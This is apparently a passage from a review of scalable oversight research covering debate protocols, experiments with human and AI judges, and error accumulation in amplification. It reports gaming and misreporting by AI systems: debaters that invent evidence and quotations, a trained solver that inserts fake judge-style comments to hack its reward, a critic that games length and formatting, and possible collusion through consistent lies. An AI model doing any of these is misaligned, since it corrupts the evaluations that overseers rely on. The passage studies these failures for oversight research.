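Bob may also be unable to find the flaw he is supposed to show the judge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob has to choose a step to challenge, his chance of choosing the false one is 1 in 1,000. A judge who sides with Alice whenever Bob fails will accept false conclusions, but a judge who rejects every such argument will also reject true conclusions that need 1,000 steps.

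*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, so he does not have to find the false one. Alice's division must be stable, meaning that tiny changes in Bob's estimates should not change her conclusion. For instance, if she is defending a change to a program, her tests should together make it likely that the program works, even if Bob is unsure about each test. An honest Alice can always win if she has a stable division into solvable parts. The protocol rejects unstable arguments. An honest Bob beats a dishonest Alice on average, using about as much computation as she does.

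### Arguments that a few false claims cannot overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns the demand for stability into a simpler game. Alice wants to show that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers meet both conditions. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and the debate continues about that paper.

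If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers meet the description, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 entries are false. Bob therefore has more than a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one at random. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, one false entry could change the majority, and Bob's chance might be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that such a list is too sensitive to errors, and Alice then loses immediately.

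The same reasoning applies to other rules for combining claims. A group of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob chooses a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that give every critical group a total of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest number that makes this possible. Li and colleagues call ρ the fractional block sensitivity. When Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a critical group, because correcting them would produce the right conclusion. Bob therefore picks one of these false answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

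Alice then has to defend the chosen sub-claim in the same way, and after d levels the human answers a question simple enough to judge directly. Bob's chance of following a lie to the last level is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. Over 191 repeated debates, he has a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking everything, with 99 sub-claims under each claim, would need about 970,000 answers. But the saving depends on the argument being shallow, because with ten levels Bob's chance in one debate would fall to about one in a million.

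This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the end are all different. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − α, whichever way the human would answer, a checker needs at least

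(1 − 2α) · ρᵈ

answers. For the three-level example and a 5% chance of error, this is 58. The bound applies even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. With fewer questions, there is always another possible set of human answers that would reverse the conclusion and that the checker would probably fail to notice. To get around the bound, a protocol would have to use knowledge of how people reach their answers. Li and colleagues doubt that the methods that work for computer programs would transfer, because they rely on reading the program's code.

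The protocol still treats the human's final answer as correct. Alice wins if her answer matches it and loses if it doesn't. The protocol therefore does not protect against wrong answers from the human, although it makes it hard for a few false claims by Alice to change the result.

Human errors matter more here because the debate is repeated. If the human is always right, an honest Alice never loses, so a designer can reject her claim after a single loss in 191 debates. But if the human is systematically wrong about 1% of the final questions these debates reach, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least once.

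The designer could allow Alice a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only one debate in 64, and less often if some human errors favour her. To be sure of telling her apart from an honest Alice, the designer would need the human error rate on the final questions to be below half of 1 in 64, or about 0.8%. This assumes that Bob chooses at random, since a dishonest Bob would choose the questions that people get wrong.

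Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that rests on fuzzy judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. That is sensible advice, but many claims about safety have this form. "No function in this program contains a security hole" is true only if every function is free of holes. For a program with 1,000 functions, ρ is 1,000, so an honest Alice would lose unless she found a different way to argue for the claim. The claim that the program contains a hole has a ρ of only 1 if she can point to the function. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence than to assurances that nothing is wrong.

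### Letting an opponent rewrite the answers

In the UK AISI post on systematic human errors, Geoffrey Irving proposes a way to make debate tolerate mistakes by the human. He assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones.

Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions, which may cover at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the answer with any other. If Alice's claim is false but human mistakes support it, an honest Bob can mark the questions people get wrong and substitute the right answers, so that Alice loses as she would if people made no mistakes.

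A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds when a fraction ε of the human's answers are wrong. Her argument may have to withstand more errors than that, because the human can already be wrong on a fraction ε of the questions and Bob can change the answers to another fraction ε.

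If μ gives each of the 99 papers equal weight and ε is 10%, Bob can change nine answers. If the human would agree that 66 papers support the assumption, Bob's changes leave 57, and Alice keeps her majority. If the human would agree about only 50, one change defeats her. Bob needs an ε of only 0.1% to defeat the claim that none of 1,000 functions contains a hole. Arguments that are robust in Li and colleagues' sense therefore also do well here, but Irving's protocol tests them against errors by the human.

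### Errors on which questions?

The example depended on μ containing only the 99 papers. Irving acknowledges that choosing μ is a serious problem and considers two candidates. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the distribution of questions that debates put to the human once the debaters have learned to play well.

People may be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but debaters could learn to ask strange ones that people nearly always get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer no protection. Designers can avoid this problem by measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can always see. However, ε may be much higher on those questions, because a dishonest debater benefits from finding ones that people get wrong. It may also change as the debaters improve, so a measurement from early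 in training could soon be out of date.

No one could write out Bob's rule for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Cliff decides whether Bob may rewrite the answer to a given question. He restarts from the same saved state each time, so his earlier decisions cannot influence later ones. Before Alice and Bob debate, the protocol samples questions from μ to check that Cliff does not allow too many rewrites. The plan's weakness is that Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving also suggests building up Cliff's decisions during the debate, but does not know how to do so when different parts of an argument involve asking the human overlapping questions.

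In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be testable by experiment, but for many of the questions that matter, there are no known answers to compare people's judgments with. Irving gave two replies:

- **Spend more on some answers.** Larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes give better answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε, if the designer also knows μ, which is hard.
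- **Set ε by what is affordable.** A designer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

The first reply is useful, but its estimate of ε will be too low if the larger team makes some of the same mistakes. Comparing hurried judgments with careful ones has the same limit. The second reply doesn't measure human error. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the system can make progress only with ε set to 1%, the guarantee doesn't apply. Irving himself said this option "isn't amazing", but expected designers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

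Dai's other objection was that Bob might be able to block almost any argument. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program stops or runs forever. Alice wants to show that one program stops. If μ covers all possible programs equally, those relevant to Alice's argument are a tiny fraction, so Bob can mark them all and rewrite their answers. Unless Alice can prove her claim without the oracle, she loses even though the oracle is never wrong. Dai asked whether Bob chooses what to mark after seeing the question, and Irving's version with Cliff implies that he does.

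Irving's replies did not address this objection. One response would be to make Bob choose before he sees the question, so that he could not mark whatever was relevant to it. An honest Bob would lose nothing in principle, because people's mistakes do not depend on which debate is taking place. But he would have to know about all those mistakes in advance, which makes Cliff's task even harder. A narrower μ would also limit Bob's power to block arguments, but the designer would then have to know how reliable people are on that narrower set of questions.

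Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that the theory of error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their answers in predictable directions. If a debater can turn a person's right answer into a wrong one by presenting the question differently, Bob has no fixed set of human mistakes to mark. The theory could treat every wording and context as a separate question, but ε would then be even harder to measure.

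### When talk is cheap

All the protocols above try to cope with a judge who has limited time or makes mistakes. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfectly rational judge may gain nothing from debate. The paper treats debate as a game of cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that take no effort to send and that the sender is free to make up. In this game, two debaters must defend opposite answers, and each cares only about winning.

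In this game, the debaters can always end up "babbling", or sending messages unrelated to the truth. A rational judge then ignores the messages, so neither debater can gain by saying something different. If the judge would have been wrong 40% of the time without a debate, it is still wrong 40% of the time with one. Chen and colleagues prove that competition alone cannot guarantee anything better.

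This result is about the worst case, and the same game can also have informative outcomes, as some earlier experiments found. The proof shows that a zero-sum reward is not enough to make debaters honest, but it does not show that training would lead to babbling.

In their own tests, language models both debated and judged whether another model's answer contained a mistake. For four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that mainly rewards finding all the mistakes. The debaters often made up evidence or exaggerated their confidence. But they were told to win and were not trained against each other, so the tests are weak evidence about what trained debaters would do.

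Chen and colleagues prefer to ask debaters to cooperate and add missing information, which worked better in their tests. As a training method, this would face a problem that Irving and colleagues had already raised. Nobody has defined honesty in a way that would let us reward both debaters for it, so they might collude by telling consistent lies. Competition at least gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies.

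The cheap-talk result also depends on the judge being unable to check what the debaters say. In the experiment with handwritten digits, a debater could choose which pixel to reveal but could not lie about it. A rational judge would take a real pixel into account, so a debater with an informative one would have a reason to reveal it. Quotations from a document, or steps of a proof that the judge can follow, may work the same way. The protocols based on a human oracle also rely on the judge being able to check claims, because they end with a question the judge can answer without trusting either debater.

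Even a judge who can't check the messages directly may know enough to make honesty the better strategy. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing about it. The truth is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, and both speakers name a number at the same time. The judge has a private estimate of the truth, off by at most a known amount, and can reject any speaker whose number is too far from it.

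In the best outcome for the judge, the expert provably tells the truth. If the expert's and the quack's numbers are both plausible, the judge favours the more extreme one, which removes the quack's incentive to give moderate numbers. This judge picks the expert about 91% of the time when the estimate can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, and still does so 67% of the time when it can be off by up to 1.

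The quack in this model is easy to expose because it doesn't know the truth. A dishonest AI debater might know both the truth and roughly what the judge believes, and name a number close enough to the truth to seem plausible. The model also assumes that the judge's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the judge consistently overestimated by more than the assumed maximum error, the expert's true answer would look like the implausible one.

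## Do people judge debates well enough?

The proofs about debate don't show how often real judges pick the right side. Researchers have tested this with people, and with AI models standing in for people. Early results were favourable and later ones less so, partly because the studies differed in what judges could check and in which alternatives they compared with debate.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

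*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one of two answers. They could quote short passages, and the website highlighted exact quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate.

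The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert. They assigned the expert to defend the wrong answer half the time. The 19 participants, most of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

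Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by leaving out the passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%. They expect more skilled debaters to make better use of the evidence, but acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked.

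When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did no better with debate (78% correct) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often in consultancies where it defended the wrong answer (87%) than in those where it defended the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also found that debate beat consultancy when only the experts, here language models of different strengths, could read the text. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with weaker language models and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned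 a side.

Assigning the consultant a random side makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right only half the time. This is a reasonable stand-in for an AI system that lies half the time, but consultancy with a system that usually tells the truth is much harder to beat, because a judge can do well by accepting whatever it says. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. Debate then had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, although judges still did better with debate on the questions the AI got wrong.

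The judges in the 2023 experiment also usually started with no opinion about which answer was right. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues say they did not test what happens when a judge already has a strong view.

### When the AI is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) looks at judges who do have such a view, because they have seen an AI system's answer and know that the system is usually right. It starts from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. People did better with the model than either did alone, which suggested that they could tell when the model was wrong.

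A less encouraging explanation is that people answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest, without assessing its claims. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, while a model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 47.5%. If they copy the model instead of guessing, they score 72%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy improves on the model by only 1.5 points, and it adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

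Recchia and colleagues found signs of this rule in the original transcripts. In 399 attempts at factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people probably also ask more about questions they find hard. The rule also can't explain the other half of the original result, that people beat the model on questions about long stories they had no time to read. On those questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

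The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In one, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Without help they were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which got 75% of the questions right when asked directly. Half of the participants first read arguments that a language model had written for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

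Participants who read the arguments finished with 73% of their answers correct, and the others with 69%. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the model. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and only 72 of 192 participants got that question right. Participants answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. So people mostly followed the model whether or not it was right.

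People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001). This is the paper's most favourable result for debate, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues saw a similar result with AI judges. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and in 20 of the 72 successes GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions of the same kind over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer with a warning that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of AI-written research questions meant to help them check the answer. This group scored 73%, and the group without the list scored 74% (p = 0.19). The freelancers would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer.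 A separate group of ten people who researched without AI help scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' notes support this explanation, since several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as a reason to believe it.

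The bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and whatever misled it on those may also have misled people who searched the web. The help was also poor, since experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Neither experiment let debaters reply to each other, and the researchers say their results are only weak evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general. Their most useful contribution is a stricter test, which is whether an oversight method beats simply showing people the answer that an advanced model itself favours. They know of no published experiment with human judges in which a method has passed this test. A debate judge who knows or guesses which side the AI would choose can also end up relying on the AI's preference.

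### Debates in which one side uses rhetorical tricks

In October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reported a direct test of whether rhetoric can sway human judges in a debate. Language models wrote debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers of the original puzzle had suspected. Each side presented some facts, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. The models were instructed not to invent facts.

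The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged:

- **Anchoring:** the side keeps returning to the facts in its opening, to exploit the pull of first impressions.
- **Verbosity:** it uses more words and detail than it needs.
- **Jargon:** it uses technical or legal language that adds nothing.
- **Fallacies:** it relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.

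The study included two versions of each trick for each side of each story, making 64 manipulated debates plus the four originals. The analysis covered 369 people. Each read one debate without seeing the story and earned a small bonus if they picked the debater who accused the real culprit.

The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The side that spoke first was chosen by 66.9% of people when it used a trick and 49.7% when its opponent did, and the shift is half that difference. Estimates for single tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, which is unsurprising with only about 75 people per trick.

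In the four original debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker. The tricks therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker, but just 72 people judged the originals, so this may be due to chance.

The tricks shifted people's judgments towards the manipulated side but didn't make them less accurate overall. They helped the debater accusing the culprit as often as they helped the opponent, and people were right about 51% of the time with or without them. The accuracy on the original debates is more worrying than the shift, because only 37 of 72 people picked the right side after reading a debate without added tricks, which is close to chance.

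Even so, the experiment can't show whether debate helped, because nobody judged the cases without a debate. People who read the story alone might have done better, or they might have blamed the innocent suspect, as many readers of the puzzle had. The stories also varied widely in difficulty, with accuracy among people who explained their verdicts ranging from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the trick moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so the 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of a typical trick. However, training would select for persuasive tricks much more strongly than this filter did. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate persuasion. Because the study used only four stories, the interval gives little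 indication of how the result would carry over to other cases.

Only one side used tricks in each debate, so the study doesn't test whether equally skilled debaters would cancel out each other's rhetoric. It shows that human judges can be manipulated, but not how much manipulation would still affect their judgments if two trained debaters both used it.

The paper also reports that people were more accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% compared with 41%), and treats this as an effect of speaking order. That is doubtful because each story kept the same order in every version, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier than the other two.

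### Can judges protect themselves?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any biased debating. In manipulated debates 55% said yes, but so did 49% in the original ones. Of the 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side, 48% had chosen it, compared with 63% of the others (p = .014). But some of the 88 may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were also no better than the others at finding the culprit, since distrusting a manipulated argument doesn't help when it supports the right answer.

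Judges who explained their choice mainly by citing a contradiction in somebody's account seemed to resist the tricks. Of these 8 judges, 2 chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight people are far too few to support a conclusion. If they were no different from the other judges, a result this low would still occur about 4% of the time, and the researchers compared several kinds of reasoning, which makes a chance finding more likely. All eight had also read debates about the same story.

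The evidence for attending to physical clues is somewhat better. People who relied on them were right in 43 of 56 cases, compared with 86 of 186 for everyone else. In one story, a thief's pointed heels had left marks in a carpet, while an innocent colonel had suspiciously large pockets. There, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence found the thief, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. But only three people cited physical evidence in the two hardest stories, so the advice may help only when a case contains a decisive clue.

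The table compares the main experiments with human judges.

| Experiment | What judges could check | Accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations, answers to their questions | 84% | 74% with a consultant who is wrong half the time |
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | Answers to their questions | 73% | 69% without the arguments, 75% for the model alone |
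| Recchia and colleagues, research guidance | Anything online except AI tools | 73% | 74% without the guidance, 75% for the model alone |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, original debates | Nothing outside the debate | 51% | No comparison group |

The judges in the top row also had the advantages of working with skilled human debaters, judging repeatedly, and learning the right answer after each debate. The people who read the detective debates saw one fixed text and could not question either side. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know which matter most. Verified quotations are a strong candidate, because debaters can't invent them.

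### Training debaters against an AI judge

These experiments measured how well judges did with debaters who were not learning to beat them. In training, debaters adapt to the judge, so small weaknesses in its judgment can grow. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) studied this. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acts as the judge and provides the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

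One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles in debates about competition mathematics problems. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

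| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The difference after Alice's accuracy peaked was more important. Without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This would be valuable on tasks without known answers, where a developer can't see when accuracy has started to fall.

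But Bob also learned to hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this. Bob still used bold type and capital letters, and he no longer conceded that correct solutions were correct, even when instructed to. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

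Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less troubled by Bob's lies, because developers would discard his critiques and keep only Alice's first answer. This is reasonable if Bob's exaggerations take the same number of votes from correct and incorrect solutions, since Alice still does better by being correct. It fails if his tricks work best against correct solutions, or if the word limit stops him from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but the critic's hacking got worse.

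The result is only indirect evidence about human judges. The AI judge has a similar design and similar training data to the debaters, so its mistakes may differ from people's. Mathematical answers are also clearly right or wrong, and persuasive falsehoods may be harder to expose on questions of value or taste. Still, any fixed judge, human or AI, probably becomes less reliable when a system trains against it. Training without debate has already produced answers that mislead human evaluators. No one has trained debaters at this scale against human verdicts, so it is unknown whether a critic would offset this weakness for people as it did for the AI judge.

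Developers may never use people to judge debates during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too many for people to judge quickly. They expect AI judges to supply the reward, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. An auditor would still have to decide whether one of Bob's emphatic critiques had found a real flaw. If the auditor has already seen the AI judge's verdict, trying to check it could make them more confident in it even when it is wrong, as happened to the freelancers who tried to check GPT-4's wrong answers.

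## Does amplification reduce the overseer's errors or compound them?

In amplification, the overseer decides which smaller questions to ask and what to conclude from the answers, so they can make mistakes at more points than in debate, where they only have to pick a winner. Those mistakes can cancel or accumulate, depending on whether people make them independently and how heavily the final answer relies on each step.

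### How a mistake gets into the model

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human and X for the model in training. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, and uses the replies to write an answer. Doing this for every training question would take too much of H's time, so a second model, H′, learns from records of H's work to choose subquestions and combine replies as H would. H′ and X together then answer many more questions, and X learns to give the same answers without the subquestions. The cycle repeats with the improved X.

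| Step | What happens | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | H chooses subquestions | H leaves out one that matters |
| Answer | X replies to each | X repeats mistakes from earlier rounds |
| Combine | H writes an answer from the replies | H gives a consideration the wrong weight |
| Imitate H | H′ learns to do H's part | H′ copies H's habits and adds errors of its own |
| Train X | X learns the combined answers | All the earlier errors become X's own answers |

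Amplification defines the objective only through how the human overseer, H, coordinates copies of the model, X, so no outside measure of a good answer corrects H's errors. If H always gives too little weight to the disruption that construction causes, X learns to do the same when it judges transit systems, much as a reward model learns a bias towards longer answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The trained model, X, learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. X needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer, H, per puzzle, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But H was a hand-written program, not a person, and the simplest questions, such as whether two points are directly connected, always got the right answer. The experiments show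 that the training loop can work when H makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose real tasks.

Even so, accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next, because a right answer at one level required several right answers from the level below. The program for the network puzzle guarded against some of X's errors. It collected two suggestions for the next point on a route and checked which were neighbours of the starting point. If both were, it asked further questions. A check like this works when a simple question can expose the mistake.

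### Eighty-one simple questions

Suppose someone splits a question into three and repeats this for four levels, which gives 81 simple questions. If people answer each one wrongly 5% of the time, independently, and a single wrong answer makes the final answer wrong, the chance that the final answer is right is 0.95⁸¹, or about 1.6%.

Now suppose that five people answer each question and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

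10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The chance that all 81 majorities are right is about 91%, and getting them takes 405 answers instead of 81. But if all five people make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 1.6%.

Real errors are probably a mixture of shared and independent errors. Suppose everyone gets the same 1% of questions wrong, and each person errs independently on 4% of the rest. One person's error rate is still about 5%, but a majority vote of five people raises the chance of success only to 42%, and no number of voters can raise it above 44%.

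The combining steps also have to be right, and this tree has 40 of them, each turning three answers into one. If five people vote on every simple question and every combining step is correct, the chance of success is 91%. If one person with the same 5% error rate does each combining step, it drops to about 12%.

These figures assume that any mistake makes the final answer wrong, but many arguments can still reach the right answer despite some mistakes. At the other extreme, the three answers at each step could be separate lines of evidence on the same point, and H could accept whatever at least two of them support. The table shows the chance that the final answer is right in each case, if the errors are independent and H combines the answers correctly.

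| Error rate on simple questions | Every answer must be right | Two out of three at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | More than 99.99% |
| 40% | Almost 0 | 90% |
| 60% | Almost 0 | 10% |

With enough redundancy, amplification produces a system that is reliably right if the people in it are right 60% of the time, but reliably wrong if they are right only 40% of the time.

### Reliability amplification

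Christiano proposed a separate step, reliability amplification, to stop errors from accumulating. Three copies of the system discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad only about 0.03% of the time. When only one is bad, the two good copies can outvote it if they recognise each other's proposals as good.

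That proviso matters because open questions have many acceptable answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies can't coordinate on one good answer, voting can't reduce the risk of choosing the bad answer below 1%.

The plan is to alternate this voting step with ordinary amplification. If a round of amplification relies on ten answers, a 1% error rate rises to nearly 10%, and a vote of three lowers it only to 2.6%, still above where it started. A 0.1% error rate rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. With ten answers per round and votes of three, the cycle reduces errors only if the starting rate is below about 0.35%, even when the sound copies always agree.

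Christiano assumes that failures are random, so that whether a copy is bad doesn't depend on the question, and one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Three copies of the same model, trained on the same human judgments, don't fit this assumption well. Voting also can't help on a question that most copies get wrong. Christiano treats questions that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

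Voting can work very well where the assumption holds. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of notes, describes a system called MAKER that completed a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. A program could check the steps in that task, but according to the notes, a less reliable check can also help if it approves right answers more often than wrong ones and different checks don't fail together.

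### Easier questions and surviving biases

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the hope is that people have a higher β on simple questions than on hard ones, but the difference may have to be large. Suppose an overseer who compares two designs as a whole picks the better one 62% of the time (log odds of about 0.5). If the comparison is instead split into 81 simple questions and a single mistake makes the result wrong, each answer must be right 99.4% of the time (log odds of 5.1) to match that accuracy. β multiplied by the difference in reward then has to be about ten times larger. A decomposition that tolerates mistakes needs a much smaller increase.

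A higher β doesn't help with a bias that also affects the simple questions. If people underestimate the cost of every item in a transit system by 20%, the total is 20% too low, however finely they divide it. A comparison of two designs can still be right if the bias is the same for both, but it may be wrong if people underestimate the cost of tunnels by a larger percentage than the cost of bus lanes.

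Decomposing a question into smaller ones can remove an overseer's bias when the smaller questions don't trigger it. For example, a preference for long answers has little effect on simple questions, because their answers are short.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects that replies to one difficulty with the scheme tend to make others worse. Question size is a plausible example, since smaller questions are easier to answer but leave more work to whoever divides up the problem and combines the answers.

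### Problems that no participant sees

Suppose a web server has one function that rejects file names with forbidden characters and another that decodes encoded names. Both functions work, but if the server decodes a name after checking it, an attacker can encode forbidden characters to get them past the check and read private files. A reviewer who sees only one function finds nothing wrong, and the person who combines the reviews learns that both functions work. Every reviewer answers correctly, but the reviews miss the vulnerability because nobody asked about the order in which the functions run.

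Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve complex problems by dividing them into parts that make sense on their own, so that nobody needs to know the whole problem. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an early test, from late 2018, in which each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to somebody new. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. Participants made progress when someone before them had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser said the test didn't show much about factored cognition itself, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty.

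The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a more informative experiment on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step of the argument. Judges saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely.

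Without any evidence, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With the full arguments, the method rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so accepting 42% of the true claims is roughly what one would expect if each sound step passed 81% of the time. Ought chose the cut-offs for these results after seeing the data, and other reasonable cut-offs reduced overall accuracy from 69% to between 55% and 59%.

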